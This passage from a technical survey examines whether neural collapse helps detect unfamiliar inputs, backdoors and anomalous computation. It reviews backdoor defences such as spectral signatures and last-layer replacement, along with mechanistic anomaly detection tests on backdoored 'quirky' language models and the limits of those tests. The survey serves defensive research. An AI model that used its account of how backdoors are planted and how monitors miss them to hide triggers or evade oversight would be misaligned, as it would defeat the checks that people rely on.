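BootOOD also changes the network, so comparing it with a post-hoc detector on the original network does not separate the effect of its training from the effect of its score. On ImageNet-200, BootOOD reached 0.842 and 53%, ahead of 0.824 and 57% for LogitNorm, which also changes training without using real outliers. On CIFAR-10, training on real outlier images did better than BootOOD, reaching 0.941 and 20%.

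Tuning gives some of these detectors an advantage they would not have in practice. Kim and Yoon chose α for ImageNet with a validation set from OpenImage-O, which is also one of their five test collections. They acknowledge that a sample of unfamiliar images is rarely available in deployment. On the ResNet-50, they also tried dividing the variance by the nearest distance, which requires no tuning. This did about as well as MahaVar (0.884 and 40%).

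Averaging results over near and far collections also hides how much worse detectors do on the hard cases. MahaVar's mean FPR95 across the three ImageNet networks was 16% on iNaturalist (far) but 76% on SSB-Hard (near).

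## Does stronger collapse make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect?

Tighter clusters of familiar features make outliers easier to detect only if the outliers stay far enough from the clusters. Suppose a detector reads a single feature direction. Familiar inputs centre on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 0.2, and both have a standard deviation of 0.1. For normal distributions, the AUROC is Φ(0.2/(0.1 × √2)) = 0.92. If further training halves both standard deviations without moving the centres, the AUROC rises to 0.998. If it also halves the distance between the centres, the AUROC returns to 0.92, and if the distance instead shrinks to a quarter of its original value, the AUROC falls to 0.76.

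Measures of collapse don't show where an unfamiliar input lands, so only experiments can settle whether collapse helps.

### Early collapse through normalisation

The paper usually cited for a positive answer is *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* by Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), which grew out of the preprint *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). Later papers disagree about what it found. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan cite it in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) as evidence that collapse separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. But Haas, Yolland and Rabus wrote in a follow-up, *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (2023), that the connection to neural collapse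 "is not clear". Their experiments partly support both readings.

L2 normalisation scales each feature vector to length one before the last layer, so the network has to separate the classes by direction alone. To detect unfamiliar inputs, Haas and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each class's features and scored each input by its total density under these distributions. This score is closely related to Mahalanobis distance. They trained 15 copies of each network on CIFAR-10. The table gives the average AUROC for three unfamiliar datasets and the accuracy on CIFAR-10.

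| Network and training | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ordinary, 350 epochs | 0.915 | 0.875 | 0.894 | 93.5% |
| ResNet18, ordinary, 60 epochs | 0.912 | 0.824 | 0.841 | 89.8% |
| ResNet18, normalised, 60 epochs | 0.938 | 0.881 | 0.904 | 92.7% |
| ResNet50, ordinary, 350 epochs | 0.955 | 0.871 | 0.894 | 93.9% |
| ResNet50, ordinary, 100 epochs | 0.944 | 0.837 | 0.880 | 91.6% |
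| ResNet50, normalised, 100 epochs | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.915 | 94.1% |

Normalised networks detected unfamiliar inputs better than ordinary ones trained for the same number of epochs, and in five of six comparisons they also did better than ordinary ones trained for 350 epochs. The worst of the 15 ResNet18 copies improved most, from 0.877 to 0.924 on SVHN. Normalisation also made collapse happen earlier. After 60 epochs, the pseudoinverse measure of NC1 was between 0.15 and 0.17 in normalised ResNet18 networks and between 2.0 and 2.7 in ordinary ones.

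However, normalisation also raised accuracy after 60 epochs by 2.9 percentage points, and a better classifier may be better at detection regardless of collapse. Haas and colleagues tested four versions of the normalised ResNet18, with and without two other modifications. The two most collapsed versions had AUROCs of 0.932 and 0.934 on SVHN, and the two less collapsed ones had 0.938 and 0.944. These differences are small, but they are in the opposite direction to the claim that stronger collapse improves detection.

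They also followed 15 ordinary ResNet18 networks through 350 epochs of training. Over the whole run, the AUROC rose as the angles between class means became more equal (the correlation between the AUROC and the deviation from equal angles was −0.894), but almost anything that improves during training would correlate with detection in this way. Between epochs 150 and 350, the correlation disappeared. The preprint concluded that detection can decline with collapse near the end of training, while the published version reported an average decline of less than 0.05 and concluded that training for too long carries very little risk.

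### Training directly for collapse

Haas and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing the loss. They took the 15 ordinary ResNet18 networks after 50 epochs and continued training two copies of each. One copy kept the cross-entropy loss. The other minimised the sum of the measures of NC1, NC2 and NC3, and it collapsed much further while its accuracy stayed about the same.

After two epochs, the average AUROC had risen by 0.038 in the copies trained for collapse and by 0.008 in the others. The best average gain in the others over 20 epochs was 0.017. This comparison is the best evidence that collapse itself can help detection, although the copies trained for collapse also used larger batches (2,048 images instead of 1,024).

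The benefit did not last, and detection was past its peak after five epochs in nearly all the copies trained for collapse. To see why, Haas and colleagues ranked all the test images by how familiar the detector rated them and counted the unfamiliar ones among the top 10,000. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a perfect detector would give a count of zero. The count fell at first, but within 20 epochs it had risen by more than 500, while the class clusters kept getting tighter. Haas and colleagues concluded that the new loss was pulling house numbers from SVHN into the clusters along with the familiar images. These house numbers ended up like input C in the three-class example.

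Cross-entropy had a much weaker version of the same effect. Training the normalised ResNet18 for 150 epochs instead of 60 added 54 such errors on average, and training the ordinary one for 500 epochs instead of 350 added at most 20. The amount of collapse in a copy also did not predict its best AUROC.

The appendix shows that nearly all the variation in the training features lay along the first ten of 512 directions. Along the other 502, the features of SVHN images varied much more than those of familiar images. When Haas and colleagues fitted their normal distributions to the ten class scores instead of the features, detection was worse in every case. Their detector therefore depended heavily on directions that contribute little to the class means.

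### Direction and length

The follow-up paper explains the benefit of normalisation differently and describes collapse as an obstacle. Its detector uses only the length of the feature vector before normalisation, and classifies an input as unfamiliar if its vector is short.

Under ordinary cross-entropy training, collapse pushes feature vectors towards equal length. Haas and colleagues suspected that networks achieve this by producing vectors of similar length for any input. In an ordinary ResNet18, the average length was almost the same for CIFAR-10 photographs, house numbers, scrambled photographs and random noise.

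Normalisation removes the pressure towards equal lengths, because the loss then depends only on the direction of the feature vector z. The gradient of the loss is at right angles to z, and a step Δ in that direction makes the vector longer:

‖z + Δ‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖Δ‖².

After 100 such steps of length 0.1, a vector of length 1 has length √2. Real training changes the vectors only indirectly, through the weights, but Haas and colleagues confirmed that the longest vectors were those that had moved most during training. They suggest that these vectors belong to images with common visual features, which many updates affect, so length becomes a sign of familiarity.

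With this score, normalisation raised the AUROC of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 from 0.778 to 0.974 on SVHN, and from 0.810 to 0.887 on CIFAR-100. For a network trained on German traffic signs, it raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.505 to 0.956. When the training set was Tiny ImageNet, however, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.635 to 0.620, and accuracy fell from 46.5% to 39.9%.

The two papers can both be right because their detectors use different information. The first detector also normalises features at test time, so it uses only their direction, while the second uses only their length. Collapse can help the first detector by clustering directions more tightly, even as it removes the differences in length that the second relies on. Any claim that collapse helps detection therefore has to specify the detection score.

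### A spread-out layer and a collapsed one

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan proposed that stronger collapse in a layer helps it detect unfamiliar inputs but makes it worse for transfer, because a probe for new classes needs detail that collapse removes.

They trained networks on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, and used eight other image datasets as unfamiliar data. To detect unfamiliar inputs, they used the energy score, log Σ exp(s_c), where s_c is the score of class c. A high value means the input looks familiar. To test transfer, they trained probes to recognise the classes of the unfamiliar datasets.

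Across the layers of a VGG17, tested on four of the datasets, NC1 had a correlation of 0.77 with detection error and −0.60 with probe error. Lower NC1 means stronger collapse, so the more collapsed layers were better at detection and worse at transfer.

Harun and colleagues then designed a network with one layer for each task. Its main part, the encoder, feeds into a two-layer projector, followed by the classifier. They tried to keep the encoder's features spread out and make the projector's features collapse.

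To spread out the encoder's features, they added a penalty for low entropy. The entropy of a normal distribution in one dimension is log σ + 1.42, where σ is the standard deviation, so it goes to minus infinity as the distribution shrinks to a point. The same happens to a mixture of classes if every class shrinks to a point. Harun and colleagues estimate the entropy from the distance between each feature vector and its nearest neighbour in the same batch, after scaling all vectors to length one. The penalty is

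−(α/N) Σ log(distance to the nearest neighbour),

summed over the N images in the batch, with α = 0.05. Halving every distance adds only 0.035 to the loss, but exact collapse would make the loss infinite. A batch of 512 images contains about five from each class, so the nearest neighbour will often belong to the same class, and the penalty then pushes images of that class apart. In the VGG17, it raised the encoder's NC1 value from 1.31 to 2.18 and lowered the probe error from 44.6% to 41.9%.

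Harun and colleagues set the weights of both projector layers to a simplex ETF before training and never updated them. This does not impose the ideal arrangement of class means, because the number of corners in the simplex depends on the layer's width, not on the number of classes (100). The case for fixing the weights is empirical, since an ordinary trainable projector gave an NC1 value of 0.50 instead of 0.39 and an FPR95 of 74.0% instead of 65.1%. They also normalised the projector's output to length one, which lowered the FPR95 from 68.9% to 65.1%.

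The table compares values for each network's encoder and projector, averaged over the eight unfamiliar datasets. Each cell gives the encoder's value first.

| Network | NC1 | FPR95 | Probe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 2.18 / 0.39 | 87.6% / 65.1% | 41.9% / 66.4% |
| ResNet18 | 1.76 / 0.34 | 86.2% / 69.7% | 47.7% / 63.1% |
| ResNet34 | 0.74 / 0.25 | 85.1% / 70.5% | 50.7% / 61.6% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.77 / 2.75 | 90.9% / 83.2% | 52.6% / 63.5% |
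| ViT-Small | 1.61 / 0.82 | 91.4% / 82.1% | 51.1% / 62.6% |

In all five networks, the projector was more collapsed, better at detection and worse at transfer. But even the best projector accepted 65% of unfamiliar images as familiar, so it would be a poor safeguard on its own.

### Comparing networks instead of layers

Comparing layers of one network cannot isolate the effect of collapse, because later layers are also more specialised for the trained classes. The energy score depends on class scores, which are less accurate when they come from an earlier layer. In the VGG17, the encoder misclassified 15.5% of familiar images and the projector 12.6%. The encoder might therefore detect unfamiliar images less well even if both were equally collapsed.

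Comparing the same layer across differently trained networks avoids this problem. Harun and colleagues trained ten versions of the VGG17 with a projector, changing one design choice at a time. The table lists them from strongest to weakest collapse, as measured in the projector.

| Version | NC1 | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights also fixed as a simplex ETF | 0.088 | 69.5% |
| No entropy penalty | 0.260 | 67.5% |
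| Wider projector | 0.320 | 69.7% |
| Batch normalisation in the encoder | 0.372 | 69.5% |
| One-layer projector | 0.375 | 87.4% |
| Final design | 0.393 | 65.1% |
| Entropy penalty twice as strong | 0.428 | 65.9% |
| Squared loss instead of cross-entropy | 0.469 | 71.8% |
| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.0% |
| No normalisation of the projector's output | 0.579 | 68.9% |

The correlation between NC1 and FPR95 across these ten networks is 0.07, or about 0.2 if the one-layer projector is excluded. The most collapsed network had less than a quarter of the final design's NC1 value but was worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The one-layer projector was almost exactly as collapsed as the final design, but its FPR95 was 22 points higher. The tables don't include the spread over random seeds, so some of the smaller differences could be noise. Still, these results offer little support for the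 idea that more collapse in a given layer means better detection.

Less collapse does not always improve transfer either. When the classifier weights were fixed, the encoder was less collapsed than in the final design (3.8 versus 2.2), but its probe error was higher (57.4% versus 41.9%).

The comparison with ordinary networks, which had neither the penalty nor the projector, is even harder to explain if stronger collapse simply improves detection. The ordinary VGG17 had an NC1 value of 0.77 and an FPR95 of 94.9%. The new design's encoder was much less collapsed (NC1 of 2.18) but had a better FPR95 (87.6%). For ViT-Tiny, the new design's projector was also less collapsed than the ordinary network (2.75 against 2.47) and had a better FPR95 (83.2% against 90.2%).

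The results for ordinary networks are suspiciously poor. A detector that guesses at random has an FPR95 of 95%, so the VGG17 performed at chance and the ResNet18, at 97.4%, did worse than chance. In Kim and Yoon's tests on other networks and datasets, even a detector based on the highest predicted probability had an FPR95 of 65–68%.

The energy score may be part of the problem. Adding the same number to every class score raises the energy by that number but leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so cross-entropy does not control this shift. The shift varies with the features unless the class weight vectors sum to zero. Harun and colleagues used AdamW, which Zhao, Cheng and colleagues found leaves that sum large.

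Harun and colleagues reported a measure that fits this explanation, the length of the vector of class scores at the overall mean feature. It was 37 in the ordinary VGG17 and 31 in the ordinary ResNet18, but below 1 in the new designs, where the FPR95 was 28 to 30 points lower. In ViT-Tiny it was close to 1 in both designs, and the FPR95 fell by only 7 points. The new design may therefore have helped the two convolutional networks largely by repairing the score. Rerunning the comparison with the highest predicted probability as the score would test this, because that probability doesn't change when all class scores shift by the same amount.

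### Training on a single domain

The main argument that training on class labels harms detection concerns inputs of an entirely different kind from the training data. A network can learn to sort X-rays by disease without learning what distinguishes X-rays from other images. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that such a network discards this information and so cannot detect when an input is not an X-ray.

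Their proof splits an input x into class features x_y and domain features x_d, which are independent of each other. It assumes that training minimises

I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

where z is the network's representation, y is the label, I is mutual information and β sets the balance between compression and prediction. Any information about x_d increases the first term without helping to predict the label. The best representation that still predicts the label therefore has I(x_d; z) = 0.

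Under exact neural collapse, the learned features would depend only on the label, so if the label is independent of the domain features, the learned features would also contain no information about the domain. But Yang, Kar and colleagues did not measure neural collapse, and ordinary training does not explicitly minimise I(x; z).

The theorem's mutual information is also defined on the training data, so it doesn't determine how a network responds to unfamiliar inputs. If every training image is grey, the features contain no information about colour in that data, whatever the network would do with a coloured image. One network might ignore colour, while another might map every coloured image far from the class means. The theorem doesn't distinguish between them, so the argument depends on the experiments.

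Yang, Kar and colleagues used 11 datasets from narrow domains, including satellite images, tissue samples and playing cards. They trained on two thirds of the classes in each and tested on two kinds of unfamiliar images: the remaining classes, and images from other domains such as handwritten digits and chest X-rays. The table shows the average FPR95 on ten of the datasets. The first five rows use a ResNet50 fine-tuned on the training classes. The sixth uses, without fine-tuning, DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on a wide range of images.

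| Detector | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Energy | 65.3% | 41.4% |
| NCI | 74.5% | 36.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbours in DINOv2 | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 filter, then nearest neighbours in ResNet50 | 64.3% | 2.5% |

Other domains were easier than new classes on average, but errors of 16% to 41% are high for a task as simple as telling a satellite image from a handwritten digit. On satellite images, the highest probability even did worse on other domains (49.8%) than on new classes (41.3%). For a network trained on colon tissue, it accepted 96% of texture photographs and 38% of handwritten digits. (The abstract gives 53% for the digits, but that is the average over all eight unfamiliar datasets.)

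The most informative comparison uses DINOv2 before and after fine-tuning on the narrow dataset's classes. With a nearest-neighbour detector, fine-tuning made other domains harder to detect, raising the FPR95 from 0.9% to 25.4%, but made new classes easier to detect, lowering it from 79.7% to 61.9%.

It did not erase the domain, though. With the same ResNet50 on the colon data, Mahalanobis distance gave 12.5% on other domains, while the highest probability gave 53.0%. On kidney tissue, Mahalanobis distance gave 3.8% and the highest probability gave 76.6%. Much of the relevant information was still in the features, but the highest probability did not use it. Good detection proves that some of the information is present, but poor detection does not prove that it is missing, as Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge.

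To solve this, they use two networks. An input first goes through the original DINOv2 and is rejected if its 50th-nearest training image is too far away. The threshold accepts 99% of the training images. Inputs that pass go to a detector on the fine-tuned network. This nearly solves the problem of detecting inputs from other domains, without making new classes harder to detect (last row of the table).

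The filter rejects about 1% or more of familiar inputs, and it needs a training set without outliers. In a dataset of rock images, outliers such as a photograph of a marble countertop raised the threshold so much that 52.5% of images from other domains passed. Lowering the threshold to accept 98% of the training images instead of 99% reduced that share to 27.9%.

### Which detectors suit which networks

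If collapse changes what information the features contain, it should also change which detector works best. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, tested this with a convolutional VGG-13 and a vision transformer, four training datasets and three training methods. They used CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in a common space, to sort the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far groups. For each setting, they identified the detectors that were statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

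On the convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on datasets close to the training data. Scores that use the geometry of the features, such as the distance to a decision boundary, became more competitive on datasets further from it. On fine-tuned transformers, the best scores measured how well the main directions of the training features can reconstruct an input, or how much of the input they fail to reconstruct.

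The degree of collapse helped explain these rankings. Detectors that use class means or decision boundaries did better when features were more collapsed and more closely aligned with the classifier weights. When collapse was weaker, the better detectors used gradients or the overall shape of the feature distribution. Across training methods, differences in collapse correlated with differences in detector rankings at 0.37 to 0.70, and the link remained after controlling for accuracy on familiar data.

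Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used this to choose a detector without any unfamiliar data. They computed eight measures of collapse for each VGG-13 and trained a logistic regression for each detector to predict from them whether that detector would be among the best. They then used these regressions to shortlist detectors for ResNet-18 networks. They evaluated the shortlists by the average share of inputs that a network gets wrong and the detector still accepts. On this measure, the gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best available one was 55–80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector.

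That figure overstates the method's performance because it counts only the best detector on each shortlist, which a user without unfamiliar data could not identify. Listing several detectors also raises the chance of including a good one. The test covers only transfer from one convolutional network to another. A ranking of detectors shows which one to use on a collapsed network, but not whether collapsing the network further would improve detection.

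### New classes, new domains and near-duplicates

An average over unfamiliar images can hide the effect of collapse, because the effect varies by dataset. Harun and colleagues got their most collapsed VGG17 by fixing the classifier weights. Its FPR95 was much lower than the final design's on CIFAR-100 (26% against 48%) but much higher on flowers (73% against 42%) and on cats and dogs (96% against 76%). CIFAR-100 images are only 32 pixels wide, and enlarging them to 224 pixels blurs them, so they differ from the training images in quality as well as content.

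The DINOv2 comparison shows that training on related classes helps detect a new class from a familiar domain, and moderate collapse may be part of the reason. The experiment that trained directly for collapse suggests that the benefit can reverse quickly. In Yang, Kar and colleagues' tests, detectors on class-trained networks still missed about 60% or more of the new classes, so a safety case should not assume that these detectors will catch most new classes.

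Detecting inputs from a new domain depends less on the degree of collapse than on using a separate pretrained model, or at least a score such as Mahalanobis distance that also covers the residual subspace. This is because the fine-tuned network was not trained to preserve the differences that set the new domain apart.

Unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble a trained class are the hardest to detect. Every version of every network that Harun and colleagues tested accepted at least 98% of aircraft photographs as familiar, which is worse than guessing. One of the 100 training classes is "wing", which in ImageNet means the wing of an aeroplane, so the networks had probably learned to recognise part of an aircraft. The training classes also include nearly 20 breeds of dog. Two of them, boxers and Chihuahuas, appear in the pet photographs used as unfamiliar inputs, so accepting those images is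 arguably correct.

Reading the less collapsed encoder does not solve this. In the VGG17, a detector reading the encoder accepted 99.7% of the aircraft and 97.4% of the pets. If a near-duplicate must trigger an alarm, the surest fix is to add the distinction to the training labels, for example with a class for whole aircraft.

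## Can a break in the geometry reveal a backdoor, tampering or another unexpected state?

The detectors in the last two sections look for unfamiliar inputs. A monitor can also look for familiar outputs produced by unusual internal computation, or for tampering with a model's weights. A backdoor can involve both, because someone plants a behaviour in the weights that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a small patch can make a classifier give the same answer for any traffic sign.

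Whether an unfamiliar input stands out depends on where the network maps it relative to the class means. Collapse makes it harder to detect when the network reaches its answer in an unusual way, because it leaves little except the answer in the last layer. It might provide a reference shape for detecting changed weights, since a clean classifier's last layer should be close to a simplex ETF. Only one of the methods below is based on that idea. The others need two groups of inputs to differ somewhere inside the network, whether or not either group has collapsed.

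### A triggered input at the class mean

A network usually acquires a backdoor from training images that contain the trigger and are labeled as a target class. Because training treats them as members of that class, NC1 applies to them too. Under exact collapse, a triggered picture of a frog has the same features as an ordinary picture of the target class, so a detector that uses only these features can't tell them apart.

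The two pictures must still differ in earlier layers, because the network has to recognise the trigger somewhere. If collapse is only approximate, they may also differ in the last layer, where the triggered images can form a small cluster beside the others, like the hidden subtypes that a probe could separate at a distance of 0.02. But a defender usually doesn't know which images contain the trigger, so they can't train a probe to find them.

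### Clusters and spectral signatures

Two older methods look for such a cluster without labels showing which examples are poisoned. Activation clustering, which *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022) dates to 2018, groups the activations of examples that share a class label and looks for a group that stands apart. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) proposed using the covariance of the activations instead.

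For each label, the method subtracts the mean feature vector and finds the direction v in which the features vary most. It scores each example by its squared deviation along v, removes the highest-scoring examples, and retrains the network from scratch. If at most a share ε of the examples contain the trigger, it removes a share of 1.5ε.

The method works when the trigger dominates the variation within the class. The difference Δ between the means of triggered and ordinary examples adds ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ to the covariance, which pulls v towards Δ. Tran and colleagues proved that the two groups are separable along v if ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. For ε = 5%, this condition requires a gap of at least about 11 standard deviations between the means.

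The method can also work with smaller gaps. In the three-class network, suppose 5% of the images labelled class 1 contain a trigger that shifts their features by 0.02 along the third axis, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.005 along every axis. The gap is only four standard deviations, but it raises the variance along the third axis from 0.000025 to 0.000044, so v is the third axis. Removing the images with the top 7.5% of scores removes about 94% of the triggered images. If ordinary images also varied along another axis with a standard deviation of 0.01, v would point along that axis instead, and most of the images removed would be harmless. Collapse therefore helps if it shrinks ordinary variation more than it shrinks the gap.

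Tran and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. In the hardest of their main examples, they added 250 triggered aeroplanes labelled as birds, and the network then classified 74% of new triggered aeroplanes as birds. The method missed 57 of the 250 images, but after retraining, the network classified only 2.0% of triggered aeroplanes as birds, compared with 1.2% for a network that had never seen the trigger. When they merged cats and dogs into one class, which increased the variation among its normal images, the method still removed every triggered car from it.

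The spectral signature method worked on many of the later layers and, on average, worked best at the second-to-last residual unit. It failed on raw pixels. These results fit the idea that a network first amplifies the trigger and then discards the difference between poisoned and clean inputs, but Tran and colleagues did not measure neural collapse. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the method to models of computer code.

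### Does a trigger disturb the simplex?

A simplex is symmetric across classes, while a backdoor sends inputs from every class to a single target. Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024) therefore predicted in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* that backdoors, also called trojans, would weaken collapse. They compared clean and backdoored ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The percentages in the table give the share of training images with the trigger.

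| Measure | CIFAR-100, clean | 1% | 5% | GTSRB, clean | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC1 | 0.892 | 0.917 | 0.883 | 0.157 | 1.348 | 5.062 |
| Unequal lengths of weight vectors (NC2) | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.053 | 0.180 | 0.217 | 0.280 |
| Mismatch of weights and means (NC3) | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.142 | 0.175 | 0.238 |
| Disagreement with nearest mean (NC4) | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.168 |

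The prediction clearly held on the traffic signs. On CIFAR-100, NC1 hardly changed, although Gu and colleagues describe its convergence as significantly weaker. On CIFAR-10, they found no clear difference in NC1 or NC4. The most consistent finding was that the target class had a shorter weight vector and class mean than the other classes.

Unequal class sizes may also contribute to the disturbance. Gu and colleagues moved each triggered image from its own class to the target class, so with 5% of CIFAR-100 triggered, the target class has about 2,975 images and every other class about 475. Fang and colleagues showed that unequal sizes alone can break the symmetry. Comparing the backdoored network with one that has an equally enlarged class but no trigger would show how much of the disturbance comes from the backdoor.

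Theory also gives little reason to think a backdoor must prevent collapse. If the classes are balanced, the 2025 theorem of Súkeník and colleagues would cover triggered images labeled as the target class as well as clean ones.

These measures would be hard to use for detecting poisoned networks, because someone who downloads a suspicious network has no clean version to compare it with. The weight vectors were much less equal in the clean traffic-sign network (0.180) than in the most heavily poisoned CIFAR-100 network (0.053), so no single threshold would work for both. Gu and colleagues leave detection to future work.

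### Replacing the last layer

They used the idea for repair instead. Their method, ETF-FT, replaces the last layer's weights with a randomly oriented simplex ETF, freezes them, and fine-tunes all the other layers on a small set of clean images. This plausibly works because the backdoored network had learned to map the trigger to the target class's old weight vector. Fine-tuning trains the network to map ordinary images to the new vectors, but the clean images don't train it to map the trigger there.

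The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for two standard attacks, with 5% of the training set as clean images. Each cell gives accuracy on ordinary images, then the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the target class.

| Attack and network | Before repair | Ordinary fine-tuning | ETF-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, ResNet18 | 89.0% / 95.1% | 91.6% / 10.0% | 91.8% / 2.9% |
| BadNets, ViT-B | 95.4% / 87.1% | 96.1% / 20.5% | 92.0% / 1.2% |
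| TrojanNN, ResNet18 | 91.2% / 99.9% | 91.9% / 3.1% | 92.4% / 0.04% |
| TrojanNN, ViT-B | 96.7% / 100% | 95.9% / 100% | 95.3% / 10.8% |

When the repair used only 1% of the training set, attack success was still at most 10.1%, but the accuracy of the BadNets transformer fell to 87.6%. The transformer figures come from single runs. An older method, Neural Cleanse, did better than ETF-FT on the transformer with the TrojanNN attack, reaching 96.8% accuracy and 2.3% attack success, though on the ResNet it left attack success at 41%.

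Triggers that applied an Instagram-style filter to the whole image were harder to remove. ETF-FT lowered accuracy from about 93% to 85%, and attack success for one of the two filters still averaged 15%, varying widely between runs.

The repair doesn't seem to depend on collapse. It worked just as well on a network that Gu and colleagues trained for 120 epochs instead of 350, lowering attack success from 94.8% to 0.9%. They also tested a backdoored network whose last layer was fixed as a simplex ETF throughout training. Attack success was 90.7%, which they take as support for their hypothesis because it is lower than in similar settings. But it also means a backdoor can work very well with a perfectly symmetric last layer, so symmetry is no evidence that a network is clean.

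ETF-FT reduced attack success in that network to 2.6%. The method replaced one simplex with another, so it cannot have worked by restoring symmetry. The new directions probably matter more than the shape, which could be tested by comparing ETF-FT with a random last layer of a different shape. No other group seems to have published a replication.

### A familiar output for an unusual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging an output that a model produced for an unusual internal reason. The Alignment Research Center introduced the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means recovering information inside a model even when its output cannot be trusted.

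Its main example is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. In all the trusted cases, the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. In a new case, it predicts the same picture because a robber will swap the diamond for a fake, so inspecting the picture cannot reveal the theft. The proposed method is to find an explanation of why the model predicts a diamond in the trusted cases, then check whether it also covers the new one.

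Let f(x) be a number computed from the model's output, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted inputs. For a new input x*, we ask how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] the normal explanation accounts for. This differs from OOD detection because the model can handle an ordinary-looking input abnormally or a strange one normally.

The proposal lacks a precise definition of "explanation", which the Alignment Research Center was still trying to develop. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that researchers also need better ways to divide a network into separate mechanisms. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview from the Alignment Research Center, describes mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the agenda.

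The 2022 proposal recommends backdoors as a test case because a backdoored model can produce the same output in two known ways. According to the proposal, recognising a triggered input should be far easier than finding a backdoor in a model "at rest", when the defender has never seen the trigger.

### Tests on "quirky" language models

Without a definition of explanation, experimenters have mostly used activation statistics instead. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on 12 tasks to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and by a faulty rule if it contained "Bob". For example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. Both characters choose between the same two answers, so the output looks normal whichever rule the model uses.

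The detector combined the outputs of truth probes from every layer and measured their Mahalanobis distance from the outputs on Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the type of probe.

But the trusted prompts all contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by noticing a different name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder by using 16 names for each character. They trained their detectors on easy questions with four of the names for Alice and tested them on hard questions with 12 other names for each character. The table gives the average AUROC over up to ten tasks.

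| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor on activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Local outlier factor on attributions | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Number of new sparse-autoencoder features | – | 0.737 |
| Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The local outlier factor compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. Attributions estimate how much each attention head contributed to the answer, which should be closer to a mechanism than raw activations. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The quantum entropy detector did best, but it had access to the unlabelled test data.

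The results behind these averages differed sharply between tasks. On Llama, the detectors averaged 0.89 to 0.97 on the five arithmetic tasks and 0.42 to 0.53 on the other five. On three of those other five, Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, so there was nothing to detect. It had learned to do so on the remaining two, judging the sentiment of reviews and the population of cities, but the detectors still averaged only 0.53 and 0.49.

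More elaborate detectors made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the autoencoder detector's AUROC had a correlation of 0.99 with that of Mahalanobis distance. EleutherAI, the nonprofit that ran these tests, reports in its *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* that its attribution methods did not consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

The detectors' success depended mostly on how far apart the two characters' activations were. Johnston and colleagues measured this with a ratio S, the squared distance between the two means divided by the total variance. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. For two equally large groups with equal variance, the CDNV is 1/S − 1/4, so these values correspond to a CDNV of about 100 and 10. Activation detectors can therefore work on groups that are nowhere near collapse, because the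 groups need to differ only in directions where ordinary inputs vary little.

EleutherAI called the results discouraging in *mad research update 2* and gave the work a lower priority. It concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect.

### Comparing inputs through the weights

Another weakness of activation detectors is that an attacker can train a model to make triggered inputs resemble ordinary ones internally. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) avoids activations and compares how the model's responses to different inputs change when its weights are changed.

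One anomaly detection method makes many slightly altered copies of the network by taking random steps around its trained weights. For each copy, it computes the loss on a set of trusted examples and on the new input, using the original network's answer as the new input's label. If the network processes two inputs using the same mechanisms, their losses should rise and fall together across the copies. The method flags the new input as anomalous if its losses have a low average correlation with those of the trusted examples.

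In principle, a break in the geometry could reveal tampering even if the last layer had collapsed exactly. Two inputs can have the same last-layer features in the original network, but if their activations differ in earlier layers, a change to an early weight will generally move their last-layer features by different amounts.

The table gives the AUROC on fine-tuned language models. TED is a detector that uses topological properties of activations.

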